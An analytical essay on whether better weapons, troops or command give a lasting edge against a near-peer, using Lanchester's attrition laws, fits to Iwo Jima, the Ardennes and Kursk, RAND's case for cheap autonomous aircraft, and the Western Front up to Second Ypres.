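# Does Qualitative Military Superiority Give a Lasting Advantage Against a Near-Peer Opponent?

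## What counts as qualitative superiority and as a lasting advantage

A state has qualitative military superiority when each unit of its force is more effective than the opponent's, through better weapons, more skilful troops or sounder command, regardless of how many units it has. People have long disputed whether this wins wars against an opponent of similar strength. Suppose two states with similar populations, industries and armies go to war, and one has a better tank, better trained crews or a general staff that makes fewer mistakes. That state may defeat the other's army in the first weeks, or the other state may survive those weeks, work out what caused its losses, replace them and fight on until the advantage no longer matters. The same question now arises about artificial intelligence that could plan campaigns better than human staffs.

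### Weapons, skill and judgement

Weapons are the easiest kind of quality to compare. In *Winning Without Technological Advantage*, a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, Tollast and Watling (2026) say a force has a technological advantage if its equipment is more efficient than the enemy's or gives it tactical options the enemy lacks. In 1991, for example, the United States could watch Iraq by satellite, while Iraqi forces had no reconnaissance beyond the horizon.

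Even weapons are hard to rank, though. The German MG42 machine gun of the Second World War fired 25 rounds a second, but its crew had to change the barrel so often that Richard Fisher, in a technical comparison, rated it only marginally better than the British Bren gun. The overwhelming majority of Allied soldiers who had faced it disagreed. Comparing machines one by one can also miss how well they work together. Much French equipment in 1940 was as good as the German equivalent or better, but German mobile radios let tanks, guns and aircraft coordinate faster than French commanders could respond.

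Troop skill and tactics are separate from equipment. On the Golan Heights in 1973, Israeli troops were far more proficient than the more numerous Syrians, with excellent gunnery and well-chosen positions. They held but suffered heavy losses, and few Israeli reserves remained when the Syrian attack ran out of strength. It is difficult to say how much of the result was due to the gunners and how much to the ground they were defending.

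Command judgement is the choice of where, when and whether to fight. In June 1967 many of Israel's fighters were inferior to the MiG-21s of its Arab opponents, and its best were roughly equal to them. Israeli commanders struck first and destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground, so the relative quality of the aircraft hardly mattered. The Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor rested on similar reasoning but failed to destroy the American carriers.

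Engineers can test a gun on a range, and exercises reveal something about crews, but a strategic decision happens only once, and its result reflects luck as well as the commander's judgement. The strategic theorist Colin Gray argued in Military Strategy Magazine that nobody knows whether a strategy is good enough until they try it in the field. He added that it need not be brilliant unless one's own side has major weaknesses, the luck is very bad or the enemy has an exceptionally gifted strategist. If Gray is right, the value of better judgement depends a good deal on who leads the other side.

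### The usual explanations of victory

Some theories explain victory by numbers rather than quality. Shawn Woodford's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (The Dupuy Institute, 2016) summarises how the political scientist Stephen Biddle sorted existing theories into numbers, technology and force employment. Theories of numbers are based on troops, population, production or money, and include rules of thumb such as the three-to-one advantage that an attacker supposedly needs. Some theories of technology hold that the weapons of an era favour attackers or defenders regardless of who owns them, while others compare the two sides' weapons. Force employment means tactics and doctrine, but Biddle also includes skill, morale and leadership. He considered all of these theories plausible but unproven.

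Biddle favors force employment in *Military Power*, arguing that it has mattered more since 1900 because armies need it to survive increasingly lethal weapons. But he concedes, according to a 2006 post on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, that Coalition technology would probably have won the 1991 Gulf War whatever the tactics. The post also discusses a student's counterexample, that in 1950 overwhelming numbers allowed the Chinese army to soundly defeat an American army in Korea that had better technology and better force employment.

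Trevor Dupuy, an American analyst of combat data, tried to combine every factor into one measure, combat power. He wrote, in a passage that The Dupuy Institute reprints, that whenever an outnumbered force won, its combat power was greater than the loser's once the circumstances of the battle were counted. This rule is informative only if analysts can measure combat power before the battle, because an analyst who infers that power from the result will never find an exception.

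### Levels of war

An army can be better than its opponent at fighting battles but worse at choosing which ones to fight. *Campaigning* (1997), a U.S. Marine Corps doctrine manual, distinguishes three levels of war. The tactical level concerns defeating an enemy force at a particular time and place. At the strategic level, a state uses its armed forces to achieve its policy aims. At the operational level, which links the two, commanders decide when, where and for what purpose to give or refuse battle, so that many separate fights add up to a strategic result. A campaign is a series of operations with a common objective, usually in one theatre.

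Superiority at one level, such as equipment, need not carry over to the next. In its wars with Chad in the 1980s, Libya had bombers, attack helicopters, armour and heavy artillery, and won a string of battles between 1981 and 1983. Chad later obtained portable missiles and some American satellite intelligence. The intelligence was coarse and slow to arrive, but it was still useful because the Libyans took even longer to move across hundreds of miles of desert. Libya still had better equipment in 1987, but according to Tollast and Watling, the Chadians used their mobility to choose engagements in which Libyan firepower counted for little, and inflicted serious defeats that year at Wadi Doum, Fada and Faya-Largeau.

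A success much larger than a single battle can also fail to produce a strategic result. In March 1918, 74 German divisions broke into the British line in France, advanced up to 40 miles and captured more than 75,000 soldiers. British and French reserves then arrived by rail and, according to The Dupuy Institute, stopped the offensive in early April.

In *The Effectiveness of Military Organizations*, Millett, Murray and Watman (1987) add a political level, at which armed forces obtain money, industrial capacity and recruits from their own government, and argue that each level should be judged separately. They rate the Finns in the Winter War of 1939–40, and the Germans against the Soviet Union in 1941–45, as operationally more effective than the opponents who beat them. They also doubt that any military is fully effective at every level at once, because the levels can conflict. American troops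 in Vietnam might have fought better by fighting at close range instead of relying on artillery and air strikes, but the extra casualties would probably have reduced their support at home.

The U.S. Marine Corps holds that tactical competence can rarely win despite operational incompetence. This is a maxim for officers, not a measured result, but if it is true, an edge in command judgement should be worth more than an equal edge in gunnery.

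### What makes an opponent a near-peer

A near-peer opponent has comparable resources, technology and military competence, so it can copy an advantage, counter it, or replace the losses it causes. The U.S. Army's field manual of 1976 told officers to expect such an enemy, with weapons generally as effective as their own, and more of them. A later U.S. Army volume describes rivals who studied American methods during the long wars in Iraq and Afghanistan and adapted their own forces, while advanced technology spread around the world.

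Colonial conquests are weak evidence about near-peer opponents. At Isandlwana in 1879, 15,000 Zulu troops with spears defeated more than 1,800 British troops with rifles and artillery. Tollast and Watling warn against drawing general lessons from upsets of this kind, which often result from a commander's tactical errors. Britain's eventual victory in the war is also a poor guide, because Britain could replace what it lost at Isandlwana, while the Zulu kingdom had no industry to make rifles and shells. Britain's superior weapons therefore had as long as they needed to take effect, which a near-peer would try to prevent.

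The size of the gap matters too. Tollast and Watling use the word "overmatch" for a gap so wide that the outcome of a direct engagement should be certain. In their example, the American F-16V is a better fighter than the Russian Su-35S, yet well-trained Su-35S pilots with a sound plan could stop F-16Vs from completing their mission. The same pilots would struggle to detect the stealthy F-22 at all, and their training would probably not save them. A near-peer may be overmatched in one field but, by definition, not in most.

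Outside help makes it harder to judge whether an opponent is a near-peer. In their war against the Soviet Union in the 1980s, Afghan fighters started with Lee-Enfield rifles and ended with Stinger anti-aircraft missiles. An American airlift helped Israel rebuild its forces in 1973. A state's ability to replace its losses depends on what its suppliers provide.

### Battles, campaigns, wars and what comes after

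Winning a battle, a campaign or a war differs from keeping the advantage afterwards, and each differs from the others, but writers on military superiority often treat them as the same. Germany won its campaign in France in 1940 but lost the war. Britain was on the winning side in both world wars, but Biddle, in *Strategy in War* (2007), calls those victories Pyrrhic because they exhausted the country and ended its economic dominance.

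The word "decisive" also has more than one meaning. Gray, as quoted in a Small Wars Journal essay, uses "decisive victory" for one that settles a campaign, though not necessarily the war. A stricter definition is more useful for asking whether quality wins wars. Under it, a victory is decisive only if the military result settles the political question over which the states fought. The reason, according to the essay, is that an enemy whose will to fight survives can rebuild its forces or turn to insurgency, and for Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, only the last victory was decisive. Betts (2001) traces the familiar complaint about winning the battles and losing the war to a missing link between military operations and political aims, which better weapons would not repair. Gray (2002), in *Defining and Achieving Decisive Victory*, adds two lesser outcomes, "strategic success" and "strategic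 advantage", that may still serve a government's policy well enough.

An advantage is lasting if it persists long enough to settle the war or the rivalry while the opponent is trying to remove it. How long that takes depends on the conflict. An advantage that lasts six weeks is enough in a five-week war but not in a four-year one.

An opponent absorbs an advantage when its adaptation, numbers or reserves cancel the advantage before it decides the war. This can happen while the weapon is still improving. Germany built larger and more sophisticated submarines throughout the Second World War, but the Allies improved their radar, sonar, codebreaking, escorts and patrol aircraft until the submarines went from hunting ships to being hunted themselves.

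Advantages also wear down between wars. Coalition air power was decisive against Iraq in 1991 but much less effective against Serbia later in the decade, although the technology was similar. Tollast and Watling point out that the Serbs had no major innovation unavailable to Iraq. They were better trained and had seen what the aircraft could do. Their rudimentary countermeasures reduced the advantage without removing it.

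### Two hypotheses and their predictions

Two rival hypotheses disagree about whether the side with better forces can win a war before its opponent adapts. On the first, the better side destroys or paralyses enemy forces faster than the enemy can learn and rebuild, and the shock ends the enemy's ability or willingness to fight. On the second, enough of the opponent's forces survive the opening, through depth, dispersal or reserves, for it to find countermeasures and bring up replacements, after which numbers and production decide the war.

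| | If quality decides first | If the opponent absorbs it |
|---|---|---|
| Length of war | Weeks or months, ending before the weaker side can field new weapons or retrain | Years, with several rounds of measure and countermeasure |
| Loss ratios | Strongly favour the better side, and grow steeper as the enemy army comes apart | Favour the better side early, then narrow, or stay lopsided while the enemy replaces its losses |
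| Territory | Large, rapid gains that hold | Early gains that stall, then small changes at high cost |

No single row of the table is enough to settle a case. By the time American marines left their positions near the demilitarised zone in Vietnam in 1969, they had lost 1,419 dead against about 7,500 North Vietnamese, a ratio of roughly one to five. North Vietnam accepted losses at that rate and rebuilt its units, and one division that had fought at the siege of Khe Sanh in 1968 was back in the area two years later. On a map from the end of March 1918, that month's German advance would look like a decisive victory. A war may also be short because of the loser's blunders or modest war aims more than the winner's quality.

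Long wars that the qualitatively superior side eventually wins are the hardest to classify. Its advantage was lasting if it was still producing a favourable loss ratio when the enemy was defeated, and the enemy could not replace its losses, even if the advantage took effect slowly. If the enemy had already matched that quality and lost because it ran out of men, fuel or factories, the advantage did not last, and the winner prevailed through numbers.

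## How numbers and quality trade off in Lanchester's attrition equations

In 1916 Frederick Lanchester, an English engineer, published simple models of how two forces destroy each other in battle. The models treat numbers and quality separately, so they can be used to calculate how much better a smaller force has to be to beat a larger one. The answer depends on the kind of fighting. Where both sides aim their fire, as Lanchester expected in the air, an outnumbered force needs a very large advantage in quality. In January 2026 analysts at the American research organisation RAND used that result to argue that artificial intelligence will favour large numbers of cheap aircraft over a few excellent ones.

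### Aimed fire and the square law

Suppose a red force of R units fights a green force of G units. Each red unit destroys r green units in one unit of time, and each green unit destroys g red units. These rates are the two sides' fighting effectiveness, and they cover whatever makes a unit better, from the weapon to the crew. Lanchester assumed that every unit can find an enemy to shoot at and moves to a fresh target once it has destroyed the last one. Each side then loses units in proportion to the number of enemies firing at it:

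dR/dt = −gG

dG/dt = −rR

MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, finds the winner without solving for time. Dividing the first equation by the second gives dR/dG = gG/rR, which rearranges to rR dR = gG dG. Integrating both sides gives

rR² − gG² = constant

Since this difference stays the same throughout the battle, it cannot change sign. If it is positive at the start, only green can fall to zero, so red wins. MacKay calls rR² and gG² the fighting strengths of the two forces. Doubling a force's numbers quadruples its strength, which would otherwise take a fourfold increase in effectiveness.

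Numbers count twice because an extra unit adds its own fire and also gives the enemy another target, so the other units on its side survive longer. A more effective gun only adds fire. If green has G units and red has three times as many, each with effectiveness r, red's strength is r(3G)², or 9rG², and green's units must be nine times as effective to match it. In MacKay's example, green has half as many units as red and loses despite being three times as effective, because it would need to be four times as effective to match red. The imbalance also grows during the battle. Atkinson, Kress and MacKay (2021), in *Targeting, Deployment, and Loss-Tolerance in Lanchester Engagements*, describe the winners as ganging up on a shrinking number of opponents.

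The square law applies to a single engagement in which everyone takes part, so a commander may still beat a larger enemy by fighting its groups separately.

### Unaimed fire, single combats and the linear law

Lanchester thought ancient battles worked differently, as a series of duels. Men with swords fought whoever was in front of them, and those in the rear ranks could not help until someone fell. Extra men prolonged the battle without making any single duel easier to win.

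Artillery gives a similar result for another reason. Gunners who know roughly where the enemy is, but cannot see individual targets, fire into the whole area. The more units the enemy has there, the more often a shell hits something, so each side's losses depend on the number of targets as well as the number of guns:

dR/dt = −gRG

dG/dt = −rRG

Dividing one equation by the other now cancels both R and G, leaving dR/dG = g/r. Integrating gives

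rR − gG = constant

Under this linear law, numbers and effectiveness count equally, so a 3:1 advantage in effectiveness offsets a 3:1 disadvantage in numbers. An extra unit adds fire but also makes the enemy's fire more productive.

The symbols r and g now mean kills per gun for each target present, and they fall when the enemy spreads out. An army can therefore influence which law it fights under. MacKay suggests that tanks should fire aimed shots from dispersed and hidden positions, such as the edge of a wood, so that the other side can only fire back at the wood.

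The two laws also predict different casualty ratios, so historians can test them. Under the linear law, the ratio of one side's losses to the other's stays constant however many units each side brings, while under the square law it shifts in a side's favor as that side's numerical advantage grows.

### The same battle under both laws

Suppose 300 aircraft fight 950 cheaper ones, and each of the 300 is nine times as effective as each of the 950. Setting the cheap aircraft's effectiveness at 1, the square law gives:

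- better force: 9 × 300² = 810,000
- cheap force: 1 × 950² = 902,500

The cheap force wins. The difference is 92,500, and its square root is about 304, the number of cheap aircraft left when the last of the 300 goes down. The linear law gives:

- better force: 9 × 300 = 2,700
- cheap force: 1 × 950 = 950

The better force wins, and (2,700 − 950) ÷ 9 leaves it with about 194 aircraft.

Under the square law, the cheaper force wins narrowly. If it had 900 aircraft instead of 950, the two sides would wipe each other out. Against all 950, the better force would win if its quality edge were slightly more than 10:1. Even when they lose, the 300 better aircraft shoot down about 646 opponents, or more than two each. Under the linear law, they shoot down nine for every aircraft they lose.

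ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes the better jets in this example as killing nine enemy aircraft for every one lost, and adds that the cheaper swarm wins every time. These claims can't both be true, because a force of 300 with that kill ratio would destroy 2,700 aircraft before losing its last one. The 9:1 in the square law is a ratio of killing rates per aircraft, and an outnumbered force with that edge achieves a much lower ratio of kills to losses.

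### RAND's argument for cheap aircraft

RAND's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026) recommends that the American military look for ways to use AI to exploit mass, alongside deception and delegated command.

For decades the Pentagon has bought small numbers of very capable aircraft, such as the F-35 at about $80 million each. According to ScienceBlog, the RAND authors think two developments undermine this approach. The first is what the political scientist Michael Horowitz calls precise mass, large numbers of cheap, accurate weapons. The second is the money saved by removing the pilot. An autonomous aircraft needs no ejection seat, life support or pilot training, and an air force can store it for years, like a missile, with occasional tests. The RAND authors estimate that the J-20, a crewed Chinese stealth fighter,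 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter roughly similar to the XQ-58 Valkyrie, an experimental American drone.

RAND researchers credit the German Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, with roughly a 9:1 edge over the American P-51D Mustang in the Second World War. They suggest that no side is likely to do much better against a sophisticated peer. By the square law, three Mustangs for every Me 262 would have cancelled that edge.

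Two RAND analysts, Stillion and Perdue (2008), had reached the same figure years earlier in *Air Combat Past, Present and Future* by studying JV 44, a German unit that flew the Me 262 jet in 1945. The jet was 24 percent faster than the American escort fighters, climbed 70 percent faster and had seven times the Mustang's firepower. At least 25 of the unit's roughly 50 pilots were aces. JV 44 was more than 20 times as lethal per sortie as a typical German unit, but American fighters were about as likely to shoot down its jets as they had been to shoot down propeller aircraft in early 1944. From the unit's kills, its losses and the ratio of forces, Stillion and Perdue estimated that it had a 9:1 edge. If the square law applies, they concluded, that edge could offset a numerical disadvantage of at most 3:1.

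The estimate is a weak basis for comparing aircraft because it combines the effects of a revolutionary jet and the best pilots Germany had left. It may also depend on the square law, under which an analyst calculates the edge by multiplying the ratio of kills to losses by the ratio of enemy to friendly numbers. The linear law uses only the ratio of kills to losses, so if Stillion and Perdue used the square-law calculation, they would have found a smaller edge for the same unit under the linear law.

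They also name exceptions to the supposed ceiling. Israel reached 9:1 in 1982, and the Coalition may have done so against Iraq in 1991. Neither side achieved it on a large scale in the Second World War, nor did the U.S. Air Force in Korea, where it probably shot down about two aircraft for each one it lost. The 1982 and 1991 cases count against RAND only if Syria and Iraq were near-peers.

In the equations, a side's numbers are the aircraft it has in the fight, not its whole inventory. Stillion and Perdue projected that by 2025 China could send more than 1,300 fighter sorties a day over the Taiwan Strait. If the United States had to rely on Guam, 120 of its F-22s could fly about 138 a day. Stillion and Perdue put China's numerical advantage at roughly 10:1 in that case and 3:1 if American fighters could use Kadena, on Okinawa. To break even under the square law, an F-22 flying from Guam would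 have to be 100 times as effective as a Chinese fighter, and one flying from Kadena nine times as effective. Under the linear law, it would have to be 10 times as effective from Guam and three times from Kadena.

The choice of law also determines whether cheap aircraft are worth buying. At RAND's cost ratio of 4.7:1, 300 expensive fighters cost as much as 1,410 cheap ones. Under the square law, a little over 900 cheap aircraft can beat the 300 fighters for about two-thirds of the money. Under the linear law, it takes more than 2,700, at nearly twice the cost. In general, the cheap aircraft is the better purchase unless the expensive one is more than 22 times as effective under the square law (4.7 squared), or more than 4.7 times as effective under the linear law.

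### A small force with plenty of targets

Aimed fire does not guarantee the square law. MacKay considers a small, very effective force facing a huge number of weaker opponents. The square law requires every member of the larger force to find a target, which may be impossible when there are so few to go round. The smaller force has targets in every direction. Writing R₀ for the larger force's initial numbers, MacKay replaces the equations with

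dR/dt = −gG(R/R₀)

dG/dt = −rG

Green's losses now depend on how many green units there are to shoot at, and having more red units no longer increases them. When green has lost half its units, red has shrunk to R₀e^(−½(gG₀/rR₀)). The exponent contains gG₀/rR₀, the ratio used to compare the two forces under the linear law. If green would win clearly under that law, it also wins the early stages here, even if the ordinary square law predicts its defeat.

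If 300 of the better aircraft fight 950 cheap ones, the formula predicts that the cheap force will be down to about 229 by the time the better force has fallen to 150. MacKay warns that the ordinary square law takes over later in the battle, when targets are scarcer, and that the better force may still lose. With these numbers, it would win with about 129 aircraft left if the square law took over at 150 against 229.

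The result of RAND's example depends on whether 950 cheap aircraft could all get into position to shoot at 300 good ones. Cheap drones that share target data might manage this better than pilots searching by eye. If the cheap aircraft got in each other's way or could not find their targets, they would lose most of the benefit of their numbers.

### Mistakes in counting mixed forces

Armies mix units of different quality, and analysts have often handled this wrongly. Suppose a force has 1,000 soldiers and 20 tanks, and each tank is worth 30 soldiers. A common method counts each tank as 30 units and enters the total of 1,600 into the equations as the force's number of units. Thomas Homer-Dixon criticised this method in 1987 as a misapplication of the square law.

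MacKay shows why this is wrong. If the enemy spreads its fire evenly over all the targets, a mixed force's strength is its average effectiveness times the square of its actual number of units. With 1,020 units and an average effectiveness of about 1.57, the strength is 1.63 million. Squaring 1,600 gives 2.56 million, which is 57 percent too high because it squares the tanks' quality as well as their number. John Lepingwell pointed out in another 1987 article that Lanchester himself made claims about mixed forces that contradict the correct rule.

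The same mistake would reverse the result in RAND's example. Counting the 300 better aircraft as 2,700 ordinary ones and squaring that number would rate them eight times as strong as the cheap force, when they are actually about 10 percent weaker. Planners who score their forces this way will overvalue expensive weapons even if the square law is correct.

The choice of basic unit is less of a problem. An analyst can count soldiers or platoons and predict the same winner, because the change in numbers and the change in effectiveness cancel out. This holds only if ten soldiers are as effective fighting together as they are fighting separately, and good infantry try hard to be more effective together.

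### Fitting the equations to Iwo Jima, the Ardennes and Kursk

For testing, analysts use a more flexible model that Jerome Bracken proposed in 1995:

dR/dt = −gR^q G^p

dG/dt = −rR^p G^q

The exponent p measures how strongly a side's losses grow with the number of enemies, and q how strongly they grow with its own numbers. Dividing and integrating as before gives fighting strengths of rR^α and gG^α, where α = 1 + p − q. The square law has p = 1 and q = 0, so α is 2. The linear law has p = 1 and q = 1, so α is 1, although MacKay's text misprints it as 0. In the logarithmic law, p = 0 and q = 1, so each side's losses depend only on its own numbers. α is then 0, and a larger force has no advantage. In general, a side outnumbered 3:1 needs a quality edge of 3^α to offset its disadvantage.

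The best-known support for the square law comes from Iwo Jima, where American marines fought about 21,500 Japanese defenders in February and March 1945. In 1954, J. H. Engel fitted the law to American losses and judged by eye that it matched. *Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law Using Battle of Iwo Jima* (Stymfal, 2022) repeated the exercise by computer, starting with 54,000 American troops and adding 6,000 on the third day and 13,000 on the sixth. Engel's version of the square law had an R² of 0.994, so it accounted for 99.4 percent of the variation in American troop numbers. The best linear law had an R² of 0.903, and the best logarithmic law had 0.941.

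These scores are less impressive than they look. No daily figures exist for the Japanese, so Engel and Stymfal inferred them from the model and the fact that almost no defenders remained at the end. Troop numbers also fall fairly smoothly over a long battle, which makes a close fit easier. Many other combinations of p and q scored above 0.99.

The fits also imply very different gaps in quality for the same battle. Under the square law, a Japanese defender was about five times as effective as an American attacker, and the Americans won because they had many more troops. Under the linear law, the best fit makes the two sides almost exactly equal in effectiveness.

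Historians have daily figures for both sides in the Ardennes campaign, the German offensive of December 1944 in Belgium and Luxembourg. Bracken fitted days 2 to 11, with an extra factor for which side was attacking, and favoured the linear law. Fricker (1998), in *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign*, used the whole campaign, added air sorties, and found that neither the linear nor the square law fitted. The best fit had p = 0 and q = 3, which is hard to believe because it would mean that a force's losses rise with the cube of its own size, regardless of how many enemies it faces.

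Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, tried many combinations of parameters on the Ardennes and on Kursk, the German-Soviet battle of July 1943. They found that a variety of models fitted about equally well, which explains why earlier studies of the Ardennes had disagreed. None of the three basic laws fitted well or was consistently better than the others. For Kursk, all three had an R² of around 0.1.

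Lanchester's equations fit better when analysts count only the troops who were fighting. Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce (2010), in *Putting the art before the force*, report that Lucas and Dinges did this for Kursk and obtained an R² of 0.62 for the linear law, 0.54 for the logarithmic law and 0.29 for the square law. When Lucas and Dinges also divided the battle into four phases, according to what the Germans were doing, every model reached about 0.8. A model that used only the average losses in each phase did as well, so the equations added nothing to the knowledge of who was attacking and how well the defenders had prepared.

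Pincombe and colleagues then found that the daily ratio of Soviet to German losses rose with the Soviet numerical advantage, with a correlation of 0.70. The square law implies that the ratio should fall. The most obvious explanation, similar to one L. R. Speight suggested in 2002, is that commanders send more troops where they expect heavier losses. Pincombe and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole pattern, and conclude that the data support the logarithmic law.

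At Kursk, the tonnage of German small-arms ammunition multiplied by the number of Soviet troops correlated closely with Soviet losses (0.89). The linear law predicts this relationship if ammunition replaces the number of German soldiers in the equation. But for most of the battle, the amount of ammunition the Germans fired was unrelated to how many German soldiers were present. The equations may have failed at Kursk partly because troop numbers are a poor measure of how much fire an army produces.

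### What pooled data and air battles imply

Fits to single battles vary so much that MacKay considers the generalised model of little use for predicting any one battle. Pooling many battles gives a steadier estimate. In an analysis that MacKay cites, Dean Hartley found values of about p = 0.45 and q = 0.75 across a range of battles. The exponent α is then 0.70, so a force outnumbered 3:1 needs a quality edge of only about 2.2:1, less than the 3:1 that the linear law requires. Mikhail Osipov, a Russian who developed similar equations independently in 1915, proposed an exponent of 1.5 for large battles. The table applies each exponent to the 300 aircraft with a ninefold edge.

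| Exponent α | Edge that offsets a 3:1 disadvantage | Cheap aircraft needed to match the 300 | Their cost, if the 300 cost 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (square law) | 9:1 | 900 | 0.64 |
| 1.5 (Osipov) | 5.2:1 | about 1,300 | 0.92 |
| 1 (linear law) | 3:1 | 2,700 | 1.9 |
| 0.70 (Hartley) | 2.2:1 | about 6,900 | 4.9 |

With RAND's figures, cheap aircraft are the better purchase only if α is above about 1.42. Hartley's exponent should not be used on its own to decide which aircraft to buy, because it comes from a mixture of battles and could be affected by commanders' decisions, which also complicate the analysis of Kursk. Air combat also has less cover than a land battle and no front line.

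Horwood, MacKay and Price tested the square law on air battles in *Concentration and Asymmetry in Air Combat* and rejected it. They estimated the exponent relating each side's numbers to its fighting strength. It was 0.8 for the Royal Air Force and 1.3 for the Luftwaffe in the Battle of Britain, and 1.3 for the Americans and 0.9 for the Japanese in the Pacific air war of 1942–45. The ratio of forces explained less than 5 percent of the variation in the ratio of losses over Britain, and the Pacific results were similar. All four exponents are below 1.42, the value at which having 4.7 times as many aircraft would match the ninefold gain from better ones. Even at 1.3, that many aircraft multiply a force's strength by only about 7.5.

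Daily totals combine many separate engagements, which makes it harder to tell the laws apart. Horwood and colleagues therefore put more weight on records of individual encounters over Vietnam between January 1965 and July 1967. American losses did not depend significantly on how many aircraft either side had. North Vietnamese losses to American F-4 fighters rose with the numbers on both sides. Larger American formations therefore shot down more aircraft but were no safer. The North Vietnamese did best by sending up a few aircraft at a time and avoiding big fights.

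Only one of their data sets, a comparison of twelve Second World War campaigns, offered any support for the square law. The figures were totals for whole campaigns, and the aircraft and crews differed in quality as well as numbers, so nobody could separate the two effects.

The Dupuy Institute's *Lanchester equations have been weighed* (2016) counts nine tests of the equations against the institute's land-combat data, eight of them done by outsiders without the institute's knowledge. None established the square law, and none really established the linear law either. The institute has an interest in the outcome, since its founder devised a rival way of measuring combat power, but Lucas and Turkes reached much the same conclusion.

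On this evidence, the square law overstates how much quality an outnumbered force needs, at least in the battles analysts have been able to study. RAND's case for cheap aircraft therefore depends on whether drones can concentrate their fire in a way that human pilots did not. They may be able to, but the example of the Mustangs and the Me 262 is not evidence that they can.

### Terrain, withdrawal, reinforcement and learning

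Lanchester's equations assume that the opposing forces never change and fight to the last unit. Atkinson and colleagues start from the square law but relax some of these assumptions.

Terrain can stop a force from using its numbers. At Ein-A-Tinna in 1982, six Syrian tanks beat about 30 Israeli tanks because the ground forced the Israelis into a single column and the Syrians faced one tank at a time. If an army can deploy only half its force at once and replaces losses from the other half, its fighting strength falls by a quarter. An army that cannot tell which targets it has already destroyed wastes shots on wrecks, which halves its strength in the simplest version of the model.

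Either handicap would reverse the result of RAND's example. The 950 cheap aircraft have only 11 percent more strength than the 300 better ones, so they lose if they cannot recognise their own kills, or if fewer than about 650 of them can engage at once. The better force might have the same problems, and then the cheap force would have a larger margin.

Most armies also withdraw long before they are destroyed. Atkinson and colleagues consider an attacker that can deploy only a third of its force, cannot assess the damage it does, and gives up after losing three-quarters of its units. To match a defender with the same number of units, it must be about four times as effective or bring twice as many units. They suggest that such handicaps may explain the three-to-one rule for attackers. A loser that withdraws also keeps some of its army, so a lopsided battle need not end the war.

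Reinforcement is easy to add to the equations, as Engel did for Iwo Jima, but the result then depends on how many replacements each side can send. In the first half of 1944 the Luftwaffe shot down 2,216 Allied aircraft by day over Germany and lost 2,010 of its own. An exchange that even would normally suggest a stalemate, but the Americans were flying about eleven times as many effective combat sorties in Europe as in 1943, while Germany was running short of pilots and fuel. Horwood and colleagues warn against mistaking such a material advantage for proof that larger formations fight better. In the example of the 300 aircraft, the better force can defeat 2,700 cheap ones in total under the linear law, however gradually they arrive. An enemy that can build more than that will win the war even if it does badly in every battle.

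Learning is harder to include, because both laws treat r and g as fixed. Lucas and Turkes found that no version with constant effectiveness fitted Kursk or the Ardennes very well. Stymfal's estimate of how many Americans each defender put out of action at Iwo Jima varied widely from day to day and tended to fall during the battle. The marines may have been learning, or the Japanese may have been running out of food, ammunition and good positions. The estimate is not enough to tell these explanations apart, and it also relies on calculated Japanese numbers.

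A smaller force must keep more of its qualitative edge to win if the enemy finds a countermeasure early. Suppose the linear law applies and the 300 aircraft keep their ninefold edge until they have shot down half of the 950. They will have lost about 53, and the remaining 247 will win if they are still about twice as effective as their opponents. If the enemy finds the countermeasure after losing only 100 aircraft, the smaller force must stay about three times as effective to win, and more than that if the enemy receives replacements.

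## Why new weapons did not break the Western Front, 1914–18

The armies on the Western Front had similar industries, weapons and training, and each side repeatedly attacked with weapons or tactics the other had never faced. Germany released chlorine gas in April 1915. Britain massed its tanks in November 1917, and in March 1918 Germany combined new infantry tactics with a short surprise bombardment. Each attack opened a large gap in the enemy's line, but the defenders closed it within days or weeks.

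### How defenders closed a gap

Western and central Europe had no major war between 1871 and 1914. In those years, according to 1914-1918-online's *Military Developments of World War I*, armies acquired bolt-action rifles, machine guns and rapid-firing artillery, while their soldiers still moved at the speed of a man or a horse. In August and September 1914 both sides looked for an open flank but found none because so many troops lined the frontiers. Fire killed men in the open so quickly that the survivors dug in. By the end of the year two lines of trenches ran from Switzerland to the North Sea.

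Attackers willing to lose many men and fire many shells could usually take the enemy's forward position, and often the second line too. By then their leading infantry were exhausted and their guns were firing at maximum range. Fresh troops had to walk forward, and horses had to drag the guns, over ground that the bombardment had torn up. Meanwhile the defenders brought reserves to the threatened sector along intact roads and railways.

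Depth and speed mattered so much because they affected how many fresh divisions the defender could bring in before the attackers got through. Suppose the defences are d kilometres deep, the attackers advance v kilometres a day, and the defender can bring in n divisions a day. The attackers need d/v days to get through, and in that time nd/v fresh divisions arrive. With invented figures of 12 kilometres, 3 kilometres a day and four divisions a day, the attackers meet 16 fresh divisions. If they move twice as fast, or the defences are half as deep, they meet eight. A weapon that kills twice as many men in the front trench does not change this number unless it also speeds up the advance.

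Communications favoured the defender as well. Telephones worked well enough from a fixed position, but advancing infantry had to send messengers back to ask for artillery support, which sometimes took hours. Attackers therefore set the artillery's timetable in advance. In a creeping barrage, the gunners moved their fire forward on schedule, and the infantry followed so closely that some of the shells hit them. Officers at the front could do little if machine guns held up the advance or an unexpected opening appeared. Preparatory bombardments, which could last weeks, also showed the defender where to send his reserves.

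Crowding was only part of the problem. Armies on the Eastern Front had far more space, and their trench lines never became as rigid, but operations there stagnated too because movement was just as slow.

### Chlorine at Ypres, April 1915

On 22 April 1915, at Ypres in Belgium, German troops released 160 tons of chlorine from cylinders dug into their front trenches, according to Veterans Affairs Canada's *2nd Battle of Ypres*. The wind carried the gas over unprotected French troops, and those who could escape fled. The attack opened a gap about 7 kilometres wide in the Allied line, but the Germans advanced only about 3 kilometres.

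Canadian units next to the gap moved sideways to cover it, and British troops came up behind them. The Canadians held on from 22 to 25 April, even though the Germans gassed them directly on the 24th. The Canadian War Museum's *Canada and the First World War* puts Canadian casualties at some 6,000 in four days. The fighting lasted until late May, when a shortage of men and supplies forced the Germans to stop. They had taken the highest ground and reduced the bulge to three miles across and five miles deep, but the Allies still held the town.

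Estimated losses at the Second Battle of Ypres were 69,000 Allied soldiers and 35,000 Germans. *The Second Battle of Ypres, 1915* attributes the difference to chlorine, which is probably too simple. German guns stood on higher ground and could fire into the Allied trenches from three sides, so the Allies would have suffered heavily even without gas.

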